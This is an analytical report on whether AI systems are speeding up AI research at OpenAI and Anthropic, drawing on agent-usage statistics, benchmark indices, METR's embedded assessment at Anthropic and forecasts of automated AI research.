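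OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would begin to automate the research judgement that Lambert expects to be hardest for models.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who maintain the computing systems.

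If an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of human time, the organisation would have about four times as much labour as before. But according to figures Naam cites, experiments per researcher had grown by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents may not have caused that increase.

A shortage of chips may also have held the number down. There was some evidence of a shortage in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its new model, Astra, in response to a security problem. The number of chips running Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting, though they may have considered them less valuable.

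Agents have relieved at least one smaller bottleneck. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. However, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text agents produced.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

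Naam focuses on what agents completed without help, which included 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts the agents' 80% time horizon at about 15 minutes over the whole period from January to July, with no clear improvement by the end. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would expect about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times what he finds in OpenAI's data.

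Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher may ask for something vague and change their mind halfway through. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent would have failed, since people also step in to save time or try another idea. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide progress.

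The 80% threshold could also hide progress. Agents passed it only on the shortest tasks. If their success rate on one-hour tasks had risen from 40% to 70%, the 80% horizon would hardly have changed, but researchers could have delegated much more work. So Naam's estimate is stronger evidence that agents are far from doing research without people than that they stopped improving.

A researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting an AI agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a day. Full automation would require agents to avoid or fix such errors themselves, and many would come up in a project lasting several weeks.

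Anthropic reports a more favourable success rate. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude Code, Claude succeeded without corrections 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic grouped tasks by difficulty and OpenAI by length, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and Anthropic warns that changes in the work can move the rate in the short term.

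Anthropic's comparison of suggested next steps, which Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models won only about 20% of the time. A model that took over all of these decisions would improve some of the bad ones but make many of the good ones worse.

### What the companies don't publish

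Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would most help measure the feedback loop. The first item is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, because published estimates differ so much that the current loop could be above or below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

They also ask how companies divide their research spending among staff, data, experiment compute and running AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed parts of this breakdown. Anthropic reported, for example, that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July. But a figure like that doesn't show how much more a company spends on AI labour as its models improve.

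The most direct evidence of a feedback loop would be the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could list the changes that improved its latest model and record whether people or AI proposed, tested and approved each one. AI proposing half of the changes that mattered would be much stronger evidence than AI writing 80% of the code. Companies might find the list hard to publish because it would be valuable to competitors, but they could release the totals without describing the changes.

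*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI came up with. Anthropic's index addresses the first of these for one company. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had said the available evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

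Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has also said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could check the ratings behind the index against the original records. They could also find out what share of their time researchers spent coding before AI and how much longer Claude's code is than a person's, which are two of the largest uncertainties in Kwa's estimate.

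## Measured progress: has it accelerated, and is AI the cause?

If AI has made AI research much faster, new models should be improving faster than they used to. The scores of publicly released models began rising faster in 2024, when AI was still little help to researchers, but they have risen at a fairly steady rate since. The best evidence of a newer acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't see most of it.

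### The public index

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting straight lines and upward-bending curves to past results and checking which best predicted results it had held back. Three of four measures had accelerated, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

The scores in Epoch AI's table fit that explanation. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. The best score among all models has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

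People invented reasoning models, so a faster pace isn't in itself evidence that AI is improving AI. The faster pace may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies could expand RL quickly while it used little computing power, but once it uses a sizeable share of their total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as that total.

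The ECI doesn't yet show that slowdown or a new acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. The difference between 16 and 14 points a year means little, because the margin of error for a single model can be several points wide. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 129.9 to 138.7.

Some releases in early 2026 looked like the start of an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But Understanding AI points out that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, it would have been slightly behind GPT-5.2.

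According to Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. When other analysts converted its score to Epoch's scale and compared it with models from every company, it was in line with the trend. A reader of the essay noted that both comparisons used the same data from Anthropic. Mythos Preview could therefore have been a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry, because Anthropic had been behind.

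Todd thought the two most plausible explanations were catching up and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it was probably about five times as large. A company can't keep making its models five times larger every few months.

### Discoveries outside the companies

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines whether people and AI together are finding new things faster, whereas benchmarks measure what models can do on set problems. It uses public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

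The clearest change is in security. The table compares how many security vulnerabilities four software makers disclosed in 2025 and in part of 2026. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
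| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The low AI shares for Firefox and Microsoft may mean that people don't record their use of AI, or that they are searching harder because they fear what attackers will find with AI. Many of the additional flaws are minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. That difference may shrink, since attackers often exploit flaws months after disclosure.

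In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the server don't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that the theorems contain no fewer errors. Researchers using AI solved problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which they found a counterexample, but METR counts only three such cases and calls them weak evidence of acceleration.

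Optimisation is the closest of the three fields to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. METR followed seven long-running problems, such as training a small language model in the least time or multiplying matrices in the fewest steps. AI made five of the improvements to the language-model record, but these account for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Its developers credit a language model with only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

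METR finds this puzzling, because researchers have reported new records on optimisation problems using simple models and very little computing power. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model use to find and fix them. AI may also be worse at optimisation than at finding vulnerabilities, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

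The improvements companies have announced are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the operation took up only about 5% of that time. If companies keep their larger discoveries to themselves, published results will show no acceleration even if their research is speeding up.

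### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work, held around 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

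On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the central judgement.

The AECI is the main evidence that METR could publish. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

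This result depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. TheZvi argues that one jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results if only the public models are counted. With the internal models included, the faster rate seems to have continued after the jump.

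Much of the difference between METR's figure and Anthropic's own also comes from the newest models. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, and 1.7 times in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic had yet to release.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report put the speedup below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate slightly below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group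 says* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the rest, the more progress it takes to solve them. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

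When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other companies did, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's trend more.

A slow start by Anthropic could account for the whole difference. If Anthropic improved its models before October 2025 at three quarters of the normal rate for a leading company, then 1.9 times its old rate would be about 1.4 times the normal rate. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high, and the steady ECI somewhat supports this explanation. But the ECI covers only models that people outside the companies can use, and any acceleration since the summer would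 show up first in models that nobody outside has tested.

METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a fixed set of rules can grade. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on these tasks but no faster on open-ended work, the AECI would still show a doubling. Scores are also close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index increasingly depends on a few hard ones.

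METR also thinks the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

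METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this is a reason to think the estimate is biased in a particular direction. If anything, METR had an incentive to agree with Anthropic's public figure, which is lower than METR's estimate.

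Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic's own analysis of its pace would follow within weeks. His argument for secrecy is at least consistent with a real speedup, because the details would be worth protecting only if they could help competitors go faster. But it also means that Anthropic most wants to withhold the evidence from its competitors, the companies best placed to check the result.

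### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which would have been the simplest explanation for the acceleration. Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run can therefore explain at most part of the jump at Mythos Preview. METR couldn't rule out other causes besides AI, such as hiring, which one researcher said was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

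METR thinks these other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The code figures fit this order. By Kwa's simplest formula, Anthropic's code output implied an uplift of only about 1.6 in late 2025 but about 2.8 two quarters later. The benchmark trend steepened before AI's help was large, so something else must have contributed at first.

However, the 80% is a subjective estimate. Hiring and AI use both rose over the same year, and data from a single company can't show what would have happened if only one had risen. A researcher who joins a company that uses many AI agents may also get more done than one who joined two years earlier, and there is no correct way to divide that gain between the person and the agents.

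According to METR's interviews, most of the speedup comes from AI assisting people. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try many more. Anthropic's models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life".

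### From a twelvefold uplift to a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger change in their own work. In October they estimated a roughly twelvefold uplift, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted by choosing an emoji on Slack, the company's chat system. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because voting this way takes very little thought.

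Even if a twelvefold uplift were real, it would be compatible with a doubled pace of progress. By Greenblatt's rough formula, 12 times the labour makes research about 3.9 times as fast if compute is unchanged. That speeds up only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, training compute adds about 10 ECI points a year and better algorithms about 7. If algorithms improved 3.9 times as fast, they would add about 27 points a year, raising the total from 17 to 37, or 2.2 times the old pace.

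Below is the same calculation for other estimates of personal uplift. It is only a rough guide, because the formula and the point values are both uncertain and METR hasn't published a calculation of this kind.

| Estimate of personal uplift | Uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.6 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Kwa, for the second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
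| Staff poll, March | 4 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Staff polls, Mythos 5 | 6 | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Staff polls, October | 12 | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |

AI could account for 80% of a doubling only if the true uplift were about seven. That is less than staff reported in October but almost three times Kwa's estimate for the spring. Better models may have raised the uplift part of the way to seven by the autumn. Otherwise, either AI helps in ways that the formula leaves out, such as better choices of experiment, or the AECI overstates the change in pace.

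The second possibility deserves some weight. A doubled pace on this scale would require algorithmic efficiency to rise about fortyfold in a year if training compute kept growing as before, and the highest published estimate is tenfold. METR had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends so much on training compute that other inputs would have to grow enormously to produce one. The figures would be consistent if Anthropic had found cheap ways to improve models on gradable tasks, such as better training data, without a comparable gain in general efficiency. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help settle the matter, but they are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

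Some of the twelvefold gain may also be work that nobody would have done without AI. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog points out that researchers who suddenly worked much faster without AI would still write less code than researchers with AI, because writing code by hand would still take a lot of effort and they would spend the time on something else.

### Whether anything stands in the way

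METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The finding is relevant to the dispute over experiment compute but doesn't settle it. If the elasticity is about 0.7, unlimited labour could make algorithmic progress at most 5.7 times as fast, and the rough calculation above would limit the overall pace to just under three times the old rate. Anthropic could therefore double its pace, see no sign of a compute shortage for another year and still reach that limit soon afterwards.

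Experiment compute is also growing, which postpones the shortage. METR's finding is about what will happen while Anthropic keeps buying chips, but the theoretical argument assumes a fixed stock.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected less acceleration than METR found. According to TheZvi, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In the spring, Todd started from Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold uplift and reached a similar figure of about 1.2, which he thought was too small to explain Mythos Preview. These forecasts overlap with only the very bottom of METR's estimated range.

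METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked forecasters about a more extreme outcome, a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. To qualify, effective compute would have to grow by a larger factor in some two-year period than it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that older algorithms would have needed to reach the same capabilities.

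At a doubled pace, what would otherwise happen once a year happens every six months. But METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress had already sped up. Compared with the slower years before 2024, a further doubling could be a tripling or more. That pace would still have to last two years to meet the study's definition.

Forecasts of full automation of AI research now differ by about five years. According to METR's *Notes*, a simple model that Kwa published in February predicted 99% automation in about 2032. After METR's assessment, Todd extrapolated the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Todd's method uses newer data, but it assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first.

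### What the next measurements could show

A doubled pace is evidence of a feedback loop if METR is right about how much AI contributed to it. But even a weak loop could double the pace, and Anthropic's chips and staff both grew throughout the year, so the doubling doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without that growth.

We also can't tell from a single rise in the pace whether the next one will be larger or smaller. The table uses invented percentages to show three ways progress might continue, as a multiple of Anthropic's pace before October 2025. In the first, the pace falls by 15% every six months because AI's help no longer keeps up with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the last, it rises by 20% every six months.

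| Six months ending | The boost fades | The pace stays doubled | The pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| October 2027 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| April 2028 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

All three values for April 2027 lie inside METR's present confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so results from one more round of models probably won't be enough to tell them apart. By April 2028, the difference would be easy to see if the benchmarks still worked. But if models reach the maximum score on most tests by then, a rising pace could look steady or falling.

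Time horizons have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results and found that they matched equally well. The curves differ on when models would complete tasks that take a person 125 years. On the steady trend, this would happen between mid-2031 and late 2033, and on one that bends upwards, between mid-2028 and early 2032. These ranges overlap, and both extrapolate far beyond METR's longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours.

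The October polls give an early hint of how strong the loop is. To reach the threshold of about 15% per ECI point, research productivity would have to double within about five points, which Anthropic gains in roughly two months at twice the old pace. Staff took longer than that to go from reporting a sixfold uplift to reporting a twelvefold one, and uplift counts only the labour that goes into research. Even the most generous figures for Anthropic therefore seem to leave the loop below the threshold, but close enough that a better model could change the answer.

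A continued rise in the pace wouldn't prove that the loop had crossed the threshold either, because more chips and staff could produce part of the rise. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a doubled pace would mean 34 points a year on Epoch's scale, and ordinary growth in training compute still supplies about 10 of them. The clearest evidence would come from a company that stopped adding chips and researchers for a while and kept accelerating. No leading company is likely to try this voluntarily, but a shortage of chips or money could force one to. Failing that, a company could publish its algorithmic efficiency, research compute and headcount every six months, so that others could subtract the growth those inputs explain.
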